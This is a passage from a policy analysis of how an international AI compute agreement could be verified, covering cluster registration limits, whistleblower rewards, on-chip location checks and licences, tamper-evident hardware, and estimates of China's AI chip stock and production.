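MIRI's original limit counts only computing speed, which favours evaders who use chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are just below the limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes also requiring clusters to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

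The largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster would then fall from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion, and an evader would need about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality. The April post says this nearly doubles the cost of training a leading model in secret. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

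However, the change has no effect at the draft's own threshold for a ban. The cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP in Rahman's table is two clusters of 16 H100s, each with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The limit would also become less effective if evaders got better at splitting a model between sites, as the Agora and Orion projects did. Rahman expects splitting to reduce efficiency considerably, but that estimate is among the least certain in his model.

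### Why purchases and people reveal more

A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes. That is about 500 times less than the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and the cluster's electricity bill could pass for that of a small workshop. All hundred clusters together would use only about 2 megawatts, spread over a hundred addresses.

Internet traffic is not much more useful. Rahman calculates that each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American connection offers 310 for downloads and 57 for uploads. The traffic is encrypted, and the evader can vary its timing without slowing the training. Capping everyone's connection at 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but Rahman rejects the idea because it would burden ordinary users.

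The evader still has to buy the chips, and needs more of them because distributed training is less efficient. It can divide the orders among many front companies, much as money launderers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring". A register of every chip would counter it, because investigators could add up small holdings that looked innocent separately. Under MIRI's draft, governments would not have to keep such a register, only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

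Kryś and colleagues distinguish such a network, run by one organisation, from a decentralised one in which volunteers contribute their own hardware. A volunteer network could avoid suspicious purchases because its members already own the chips. But it has to recruit strangers, and an investigator could join as easily as anyone else.

The company's network could also be exposed by the people who work on it, since somebody has to install and repair the machines at every site. Suppose, for illustration, that each site adds one person who knows the secret and has a 2% chance of reporting it. With 34 sites, the chance that nobody reports it is about 50%. Under the memory limit, there would be five times as many sites, and the chance would fall to about 3%.

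For this reason, Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders. But the number of insiders may grow more slowly than the number of sites. A few trusted employees could travel between sites, and a local technician might believe the machines were rendering films.

Rewards can make up for a small number of insiders by giving each a stronger reason to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. At those rates, a $50 million fine on the company would earn an informant $5 million to $15 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes similar rewards and protections for reporting unauthorised training runs.

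A tip also makes inspections far more useful. Inspectors who choose offices at random are unlikely to find any of a hundred small clusters, but if a tip identifies one site, its equipment, files and network connections can lead them to others. Some newer training methods allow training to continue when a site goes offline, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at once.

### When less compute is enough

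As algorithms improve, a distributed evader's costs fall even faster than the compute a model needs. In Rahman's table, matching a model that now needs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a data centre takes 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion, which only a few very large companies could afford. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 34 clusters and $31 million would be enough after about one year, and many medium-sized firms and well-funded criminal groups could afford that. After about two and a half years, it would take two clusters and $1.6 million, which a small business or a few wealthy individuals could afford.

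Rahman assumes that an agreement restricting AI research would slow algorithmic progress to 50% a year. The same two steps would then take about three and seven years, respectively.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction makes more owners of small clusters potential violators. If they leave the threshold unchanged, the same model eventually becomes legal to train. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that every policy of this kind may have a "breakdown point", a training run too small for governments to police.

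Purchase records and informants also become less useful as the network shrinks. A buyer of 75,000 chips needs an elaborate scheme to hide the orders, while a buyer of 32 might pass for a university laboratory. In the illustration above, the chance that nobody talks rises to 96% with only two sites, and if the owner runs both alone, there is no potential informant to reward.

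## Tamper-resistant chips against firms, criminal groups and states

A safeguard inside each chip works the same way in a cluster of 16 chips as in one of 100,000, unlike purchase records and informants. Engineers have proposed location checks, operating licences that expire, and a guard processor in a sealed enclosure. All of these are vulnerable because the suspected party owns the hardware and can take it to a laboratory. How much that matters depends on the owner's money and skill, and on what the owner risks if somebody notices.

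### Location checks by signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = speed of the signal × delay ÷ 2

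Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km through optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone both ways in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds. Replies to servers at several known locations narrow the area further.

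An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Verifiers need landmark servers close to where chips are supposed to be, so that chips in the right place can reply quickly. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

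Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. Over fibre, that accuracy requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond. A check this accurate can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it could miss a move between two data centres in the same city.

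Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Faking the delay is harder than deceiving a satellite-navigation receiver or a radio tag. Ansari regards equipment for faking delays on a large scale as only a theoretical concern for now.

A chip also has to be online to reply. If it doesn't reply, the verifier learns only that something may be wrong, and somebody still has to visit the site or cut off the owner's supply.

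### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a basic location check in Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 for customers to monitor their chips. The software estimates the chips' location using communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

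On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They could then show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, and Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites in person. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement, Voltgrid News reports.

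This rule is aimed at companies like Megaspeed. A signed reply from each chip would have helped Nvidia check whether the 50,000 chips missing from its list were really elsewhere in Southeast Asia. But the rule would not have covered Hao Global, which bought its chips as a domestic customer.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The office of Bill Huizenga, the Republican who introduced the bill in the House, announced the vote in *UNANIMOUS*.

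Under the proposed Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would decide which security measures exporters have to adopt. These could include location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations, and the department would need about ten more employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill.

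These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a signed statement, and the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly produced false documents easily. If the department accepted attestations alone, the act would add little to existing checks. The strictest option would require each chip to signal its location when it comes online.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and member of the House science committee, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite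 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that tracking would withstand a determined attacker.

The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

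### Licences that expire

An operating licence lets a chip run for a fixed time or number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops unless the licence is renewed. To renew it, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to the regulator, which signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature using the matching public key, which its maker built into the silicon. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

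In a scheme that RAND researchers described, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, 10,000 diverted H100s would do the work of 100. They would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 29 days at full speed.

However, the chips would still run normally until their last licence expired. With 30-day licences, a thief who diverted 10,000 H100s just after a renewal could reach 10^25 FLOP before the licences ran out. Weekly licences would limit the run to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator therefore has to keep licences short, but the shorter they are, the sooner a fault in its own systems would stop legitimate work.

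Petrie, who has published the most detailed circuit design for such a scheme, would build thousands of small locks into each chip instead of one. Each lock controls circuitry that the chip needs to function. A lock takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Some of the necessary technology is already on the market. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, and an outsider can verify that an H100 is running approved firmware (its built-in software). But no one has built a licence that resists an owner determined to defeat it. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

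Licences also raise a political problem that location checks largely avoid, because whoever issues them can switch off another country's AI industry. A company has to accept the rules of the country where it operates, but a state that imports chips can refuse to buy ones that need such licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could need approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has settled how that would work, including what happens if one government doesn't reply.

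### A guarded processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious of these proposals is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) by Petrie and colleagues. It routes all instructions and data between the AI chip and the outside world through a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits in an enclosure with sensors that detect intrusion.

The guarantee processor can count the AI chip's operations and enforce a licence. It can also restrict which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, or save copies of the AI chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the work the owner declared. It can record which training data the AI chip received by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The owner can later show that a given dataset matches the code.

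The records can also support a claim that no large secret training run took place. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If verified records account for 95% of the chips' time, a secret training run could have used at most about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is below the threshold for a ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the unexplained time from two such months would be enough to exceed it. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained time from month to month.

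If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer produce valid records. It may also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can audit the design. Such audits would be especially useful for rival states that don't trust each other's engineers.

FlexHEG does not exist yet. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, so a working device could be ready well before one that can withstand attack by a state's laboratory.

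Its effect on speed is also uncertain. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, and routing all of it through another processor could slow them down. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

### Three tiers of attacker

How secure such hardware has to be depends on which of Ansari's three tiers the attacker belongs to.

Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly attack software. They might alter firmware, disguise a training run as other work, or exploit a flaw in the chip's licence check. Known techniques can stop most of these attacks in principle, for instance by allowing the chip to run only firmware that its maker has signed. The H100 already has such features, but Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine. The RAND researchers warn that these features don't protect the chip from a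 physical attack by its owner.

Well-funded criminal groups and other non-state actors in countries with weak enforcement could also attack the hardware, though only on selected chips. Commercially available equipment can help them extract secrets from a chip or interfere with its checks. Bank cards and payment terminals have defences against this, but the defences take up space and use power. Ansari doubts that Petrie's tiny locks leave enough room for them. A sealed enclosure is easier to protect because the designer can concentrate the defences around one device.

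States can use specialised laboratories to open chips, alter their circuits and reconstruct the design. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one. He considers sabotage at the design or manufacturing stage a greater danger, since it can affect a whole production run.

For firms and non-state groups, the protection has to make cheating more expensive than following the rules. For states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence that somebody can find later.

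These tiers are useful, but an attacker's ability also depends on where the chip is. A company in a country that enforces the rules takes a legal risk by sending a chip to a laboratory, since the technicians may talk and the opened chip is evidence. A company in China that buys smuggled chips runs little such risk and may get help from the state. A location check meant to enforce American export controls may therefore face much stronger attackers than the same check in a domestic licensing scheme.

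### What it costs to defeat a chip

The same protection could deter a smuggler but not a state. Suppose defeating the safeguards on one chip costs $20,000, an invented figure. A smuggler buys the chip for $25,000 and resells it for 1.5 to 2 times that price, as smugglers in China do today. Without the safeguards, the gross profit is $12,500 to $25,000. With them, the smuggler loses $7,500 at the lower resale price and makes only $5,000 at the higher one, before paying for brokers, transport and forged documents.

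Smugglers could respond by raising their prices, so the safeguards would probably shrink the trade rather than end it. They would also do less to deter a firm that wanted the chips for itself, because it would have no resale profit to lose. Defeating the safeguards on 1,000 chips would add $20 million to a purchase of $25 million. A firm that expected to earn much more from a banned model might pay that.

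A state that wanted 100,000 chips would have to spend $2.5 billion on buying them and another $2 billion on defeating their tamper resistance. It may accept this if it regards advanced AI as a matter of national security.

Time may limit attackers more than money does. If a team needed one day for each chip, 100 teams working every day would take nearly three years to attack 100,000 chips. This supports Ansari's view that physical attacks don't scale, provided that each chip needs separate work.

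### One flaw in every chip

That condition fails if all chips of a model share a flaw. Finding the flaw may be very expensive, but using it again could cost little:

total cost = cost of finding the flaw + number of chips × cost of using it on each

Suppose, again for illustration, that a laboratory spends $50 million on finding a flaw and then $100 on each chip.

| Chips | Separate attacks at $20,000 each | Shared flaw, total | Shared flaw, per chip |
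|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million | $50.1 million | $50,100 |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $51 million | $5,100 |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | $60 million | $600 |

With these numbers, finding the flaw is cheaper for anyone with more than about 2,500 chips. A state would save almost all of the $2 billion. A smuggler with the 1,776 chips that Hao Global got into China would pay about $28,000 per chip to find the flaw without help, which is more than the profit. But the smuggler could buy the method from someone who had already found it, or get it from a friendly government.

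Shared flaws are worth taking seriously because researchers have repeatedly found ways around SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors to keep data secret even from a computer's owner. Ansari treats this history as a warning about protected areas in general. He also mentions work in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in small embedded processors that people had found by hand, so finding flaws may become easier.

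None of this refutes Ansari's claim, which concerns physical work on individual chips, but it makes the claim less reassuring for negotiators. A state might not need to scale up a physical attack, because its laboratory could examine a handful of chips for a weakness that software could then exploit on all the others.

Designers can reduce the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that extracting one doesn't reveal the rest. They can also correct some flaws with new firmware, and a regulator could refuse to renew a licence until the owner had installed it. But an owner who had already used the flaw to escape licensing wouldn't need a renewal. No update can fix flaws in the circuits themselves. Petrie's 10,000 locks would add little extra protection if they all had the same flaw.

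No one can know in advance whether a given chip model has such a flaw. A treaty that relied on the chips alone could therefore work well for years and then fail for hundreds of thousands of them at once, perhaps without the other side noticing.

### From tamper-proof to tamper-evident

Scher and Thiergart doubt that the protected mode on existing AI chips, which one country might use to test another's AI model, is secure enough against well-resourced states. Licences on the same chips would depend on similar protection, so a state could probably defeat those too. Scher and Thiergart also expect remote location checks to need better chip security than is available now.

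Against states, the goal therefore changes from tamper-proof hardware, which withstands an attack, to tamper-evident hardware, which shows that one took place. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors seal containers of nuclear material. A government can easily break a seal, but it will have to explain the break at the next visit.

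Most of this evidence is visible only to someone who examines the chip. A verifier abroad might notice that a chip had stopped replying after its enclosure erased the keys, but a broken or unplugged chip would also stop replying. Hardware failures are common in large data centres, so a state could blame them even if many chips stopped replying. An agreement would have to require the state to keep every failed chip and hand it over for examination.

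Inspectors would not have to examine every working chip. If they choose chips at random and recognise every one that somebody has tampered with, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − share of chips tampered with)^(number of chips examined)

| Tampered chips out of 100,000 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |

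Large violations are therefore much easier to find than small ones. Sampling about 30 chips would probably expose a state that had opened 10,000, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. The 100 chips in the last row would take about eight years to reach that total, so missing them would matter much less, unless the rule had a very low threshold.

This calculation holds only if the inspectors pick the chips themselves and the host cannot swap them. The inspectors also need to know what an intact chip looks like, down to its circuits if necessary. Cutting a chip open to check this destroys it, so a sample of 300 at $25,000 each would cost $7.5 million. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI developers whose strictest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

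A shared flaw that software could exploit would be harder to deal with, since exploiting it might leave no physical trace. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were running, for example by comparing saved copies of their memory with the declared work.

Inspectors also have to visit often enough to catch a run in progress. If they came every six months, 10,000 H100s could complete several runs of 10^25 FLOP between visits. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about 290 days, so at least one visit would fall during it.

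States may be reluctant to allow such access, especially at military sites, but inspectors who have it can do without some of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. On-chip location checks are less intrusive, because they need no visits and may reveal only a chip's general location. They could be enough for routine monitoring of a firm, but for a state they could only reduce the number of visits needed.

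Random sampling covers only the chips that a state has declared. If the state opened chips at a covert site, the broken seals would still be evidence of tampering, but inspectors would have to find the site to see them.

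## A state that makes its own AI chips

Inspectors can sample chips for signs of tampering only if they have a complete list to choose from. To test whether a state's list is complete, they can compare it with the number of chips the state ought to have:

missing chips = produced + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

Suppose a country with no chip factories has imported 500,000 AI chips, resold 20,000 abroad and scrapped 10,000. It should have 470,000 left. If it declares only 450,000, 20,000 are missing.

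Inspectors can check a country's chip imports against the records of the foreign companies that sold the chips. But China also makes AI chips at home, and Chinese companies keep the production records. A government that wanted to hide chips could order those companies to falsify the numbers.

Comparing two countries' trade records can expose discrepancies. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. This comparison isn't possible for a chip that never leaves China, because no second country records it.

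### Small errors in a large stock

As with Megaspeed's inventory, a gap does not prove that anyone is hiding chips, because owners may have thrown some away without recording it. Inspectors therefore have to accept some error, and even a small percentage of a large stock is many chips. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 1% error would be 200,000 H100-equivalents.

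| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of the stock | Time for that 1% to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 145 days | 40 years |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 100 million | 1 million | 7 hours | 29 days |

If the stock grows tenfold and the threshold stays the same, the records must be ten times as accurate to give the same protection. The scenario in the last row is not far off, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

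### What China produces

Huawei designs China's most widely used AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes many of the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The year's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure is at most 6%.

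Because memory limits production more than processors do, Epoch AI added up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
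| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 750,000 in the first row is Huawei's shipping plan, as reported in the press. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, converting the excess revenue into gigabytes at an assumed price. It calls the result highly speculative. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total already comes from Huawei's plans.

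Chinese-made memory is no easier to count. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that Huawei developed this memory with CXMT. An outsider who can't tell which factory made the memory can't use that factory's capacity to check Huawei's numbers.

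The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Many of these chips were only partly Chinese-made. Huawei had evaded export controls to stockpile over 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC. An Ascend 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million chips. Chinese firms had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect.

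An inspector who counted only finished chips would have missed both stockpiles, so the balance has to include dies and memory too. Foreign sellers' records may also fail to identify the real buyer. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but Huawei had ordered at least some of them through a shell company.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. After that, foreign records will cover less of what Huawei makes. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory.

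These figures also overstate how much training the chips can do. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Estimates of China's total compute

In spring 2026, two writers at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* estimated China's compute by different methods and compared results only after both had finished. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips by source.

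| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The rented chips are in other countries, which leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar number, which is about three times its median estimate for smuggled chips. The two estimates are not independent, because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for both Huawei and Nvidia.

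The estimates are most precise for legal purchases, mainly because the American companies Nvidia and AMD report their sales. The upper end of the range is 1.4 times the lower end for these purchases, about twice the lower end for Chinese-made chips, and seven times for smuggled chips.

Zakaria considers the total for Chinese-made chips fairly reliable because it draws on company reports. Several of these companies now want to sell shares to the public, so they have reason to report high output. Under an agreement that limited compute, their government might prefer them to report less, so their reports would be much weaker evidence.

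Even an honest declaration of total compute can be hard to compare with a chip count. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP (1.59 × 10^21 operations) a second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. To avoid this ambiguity, an agreement would have to require a list of chips by model and serial number.

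The second estimate, published by ChinaTalk a day later, is based on what the chips are used for. Nick Corvino added up the computing needs of chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and estimated that running them takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents in constant use. He assumed that these chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000. Training takes about 128,000 more, for a total of about 558,000 after rounding.

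Corvino then assumed that these 558,000 chips were only 20% of all the chips China had bought, since others were in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. That gives a total of about 2.8 million, almost the same as Zakaria's count, which Corvino quotes as about 2.7 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the last step divides by 20%. Using 30% would give 1.9 million, and using 10% would give 5.6 million. Corvino considers that whole range plausible, so the method would have agreed with almost any result Zakaria was likely to get.

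The last step may also count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. The number busy at any moment would be the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing those 271,000 by 0.2 gives only about 1.4 million.

Together, the two estimates make it unlikely that the true total is ten times higher or lower, and the writers express roughly that much confidence. The estimates can't show whether China has a hidden cluster, because Zakaria's method depends on reported or detected sales and shipments, while Corvino's depends on visible demand, which a secret training run with no customers wouldn't create. Corvino groups military systems with surveillance and industrial uses in a single category of 45,000 H100-equivalents, the number he trusts least.

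The difference between 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 100,000, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP within a year. An inspector needs production records and physical counts to find violations of that size.

### Secret factories

A state whose factory records are unreliable might also hide a whole factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this is infeasible today because a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to remain true for several years. Ansari cites Barnett's assessment that methods for monitoring new chip factories are already well developed.

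The argument is stronger because China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment. Export controls restrict its access to the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese versions will arrive before 2030. Many of the machines for stacking and joining dies also come from abroad, and their makers know what they have sold. At Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

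But this dependence is shrinking. The Decoder reports that Huawei is building its own factories and has launched a company that makes chipmaking tools. According to SemiAnalysis, export controls don't cover all of these factories. If algorithms improve enough for a state to break an agreement using older chips, a smaller and simpler factory would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centre using its chips, and they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

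### Secret output from a known factory

None of this stops a known factory from making more chips than it reports. The fallback for plants that inspectors cannot track is a complete halt in production. Satellite images and electricity data can show whether a factory has shut down, but not whether a busy one is diverting a small number of chips.

The state might need to divert only a small share of its chip production. Factories print dies on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. An Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer has room for roughly 140 such dies. If half of the dies work, an assumed figure, each wafer supplies enough for 35 chips. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s, or 5,700 wafers. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the state would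 need to divert about 0.8% of a year's output.

The factory could disguise the diverted dies as scrap. Suppose it prints 4 million dies a year, half of which work, but reports that only 48% do. It could then divert 80,000 working dies a year without declaring them. These would make 40,000 chips, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in two weeks.

Outsiders would struggle to spot a false yield of this kind. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does, so TSMC's yields are a poor guide to what is normal for SMIC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from a bare wafer, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. At a million chips a year, about 670,000 would be unfinished at any time, and inspectors would have to count those too.

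Inspectors inside the factory could count wafers at the start of the line, test the rejected dies and watch them being destroyed. They could also compare SMIC's records with those of the memory makers and Huawei, which should show two working processor dies and four stacks of memory for every 950DT. Falsifying one company's yield is fairly easy, but falsifying the records of three companies so that they match requires more people to keep the secret.

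Memory is currently the most useful of these checks. Epoch AI estimates that China can make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Diverting 200,000 of those chips would take most of that memory, and Huawei's other customers would notice the shortage.

The government could divert the 950PR instead, which needs no HBM. But Huawei designed that chip for one stage of running finished models, and its memory supplies data at less than half the speed. HBM supply will also limit the government less as production grows. CXMT could devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses.

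### Safeguards weakened at the factory

A state that makes chips can also declare all of them but weaken the safeguards inside. Ansari considers this sabotage a greater danger than laboratory attacks, and it could happen during design, packaging or production.

The manufacturer could interfere with each of the proposed mechanisms. If the factory keeps a copy of a chip's secret key, a computer at the declared site could answer location checks for a chip somewhere else. A factory that built a second public key into the silicon could let its government issue its own operating licences. The factory could also build a counter that leaves out some of the operations it is supposed to record.

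If every chip has the same hidden flaw, inspectors need to examine only one, so the sampling calculation for tampered chips does not help much. They still have to recognise the flaw, and they have no intact chip to compare it with, only the published design. At the density of SMIC's process, the two processor dies of an Ascend 950 could hold about 90 billion transistors. One of the small locks that Petrie proposed takes fewer than 40,000, so a change to a lock could affect less than a millionth of the chip's transistors.

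Even if the chip's design is open source, someone has to confirm that the factory followed it. The state could also make a sound version for inspection and a weakened one for its own use. Inspectors would then have to choose their samples from working data centres.

A safer solution is to rely less on the chip and more on separate monitoring devices beside it, which the other side can build or inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten think such devices might cover chips with no security features, though they consider it an open question whether this would work in every case. The devices would still provide no information about chips the state left off its list.

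China would have similar doubts about American chips. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, and an American agency could ask them to weaken a safeguard. But the United States has less control over the chips' production records, because Taiwanese and South Korean companies make most of the processor dies and much of the memory. China could check American declarations against those companies' records, though it might not regard close American partners as neutral.

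### States that import their chips

States without chip factories fall between a firm and China in their ability to evade verification. They have a government's powers of concealment, but they cannot make unrecorded chips. If foreign sellers stop supplying them, their stock shrinks as chips fail.

Countries other than the United States and China also have smaller stocks of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined. In a country with 200,000 H100-equivalents, a 1% error is 2,000 H100-equivalents, too few to reach 10^27 FLOP in a useful time.

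An importing state can still cheat as a smuggler does, by buying through front companies or through a country that keeps poor export records. It has more time than a private buyer because its own police won't seize the chips once they arrive. It could also buy dies and memory separately and assemble them at home, as Huawei did, though this takes packaging plants that most countries lack.

Sellers' records protect an agreement only if the seller wants to expose the buyer. If China secretly supplied Ascend chips to an ally, both governments would want to hide the transfer. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the missing chips in China's production records, even though the ally had no chip factory of its own.

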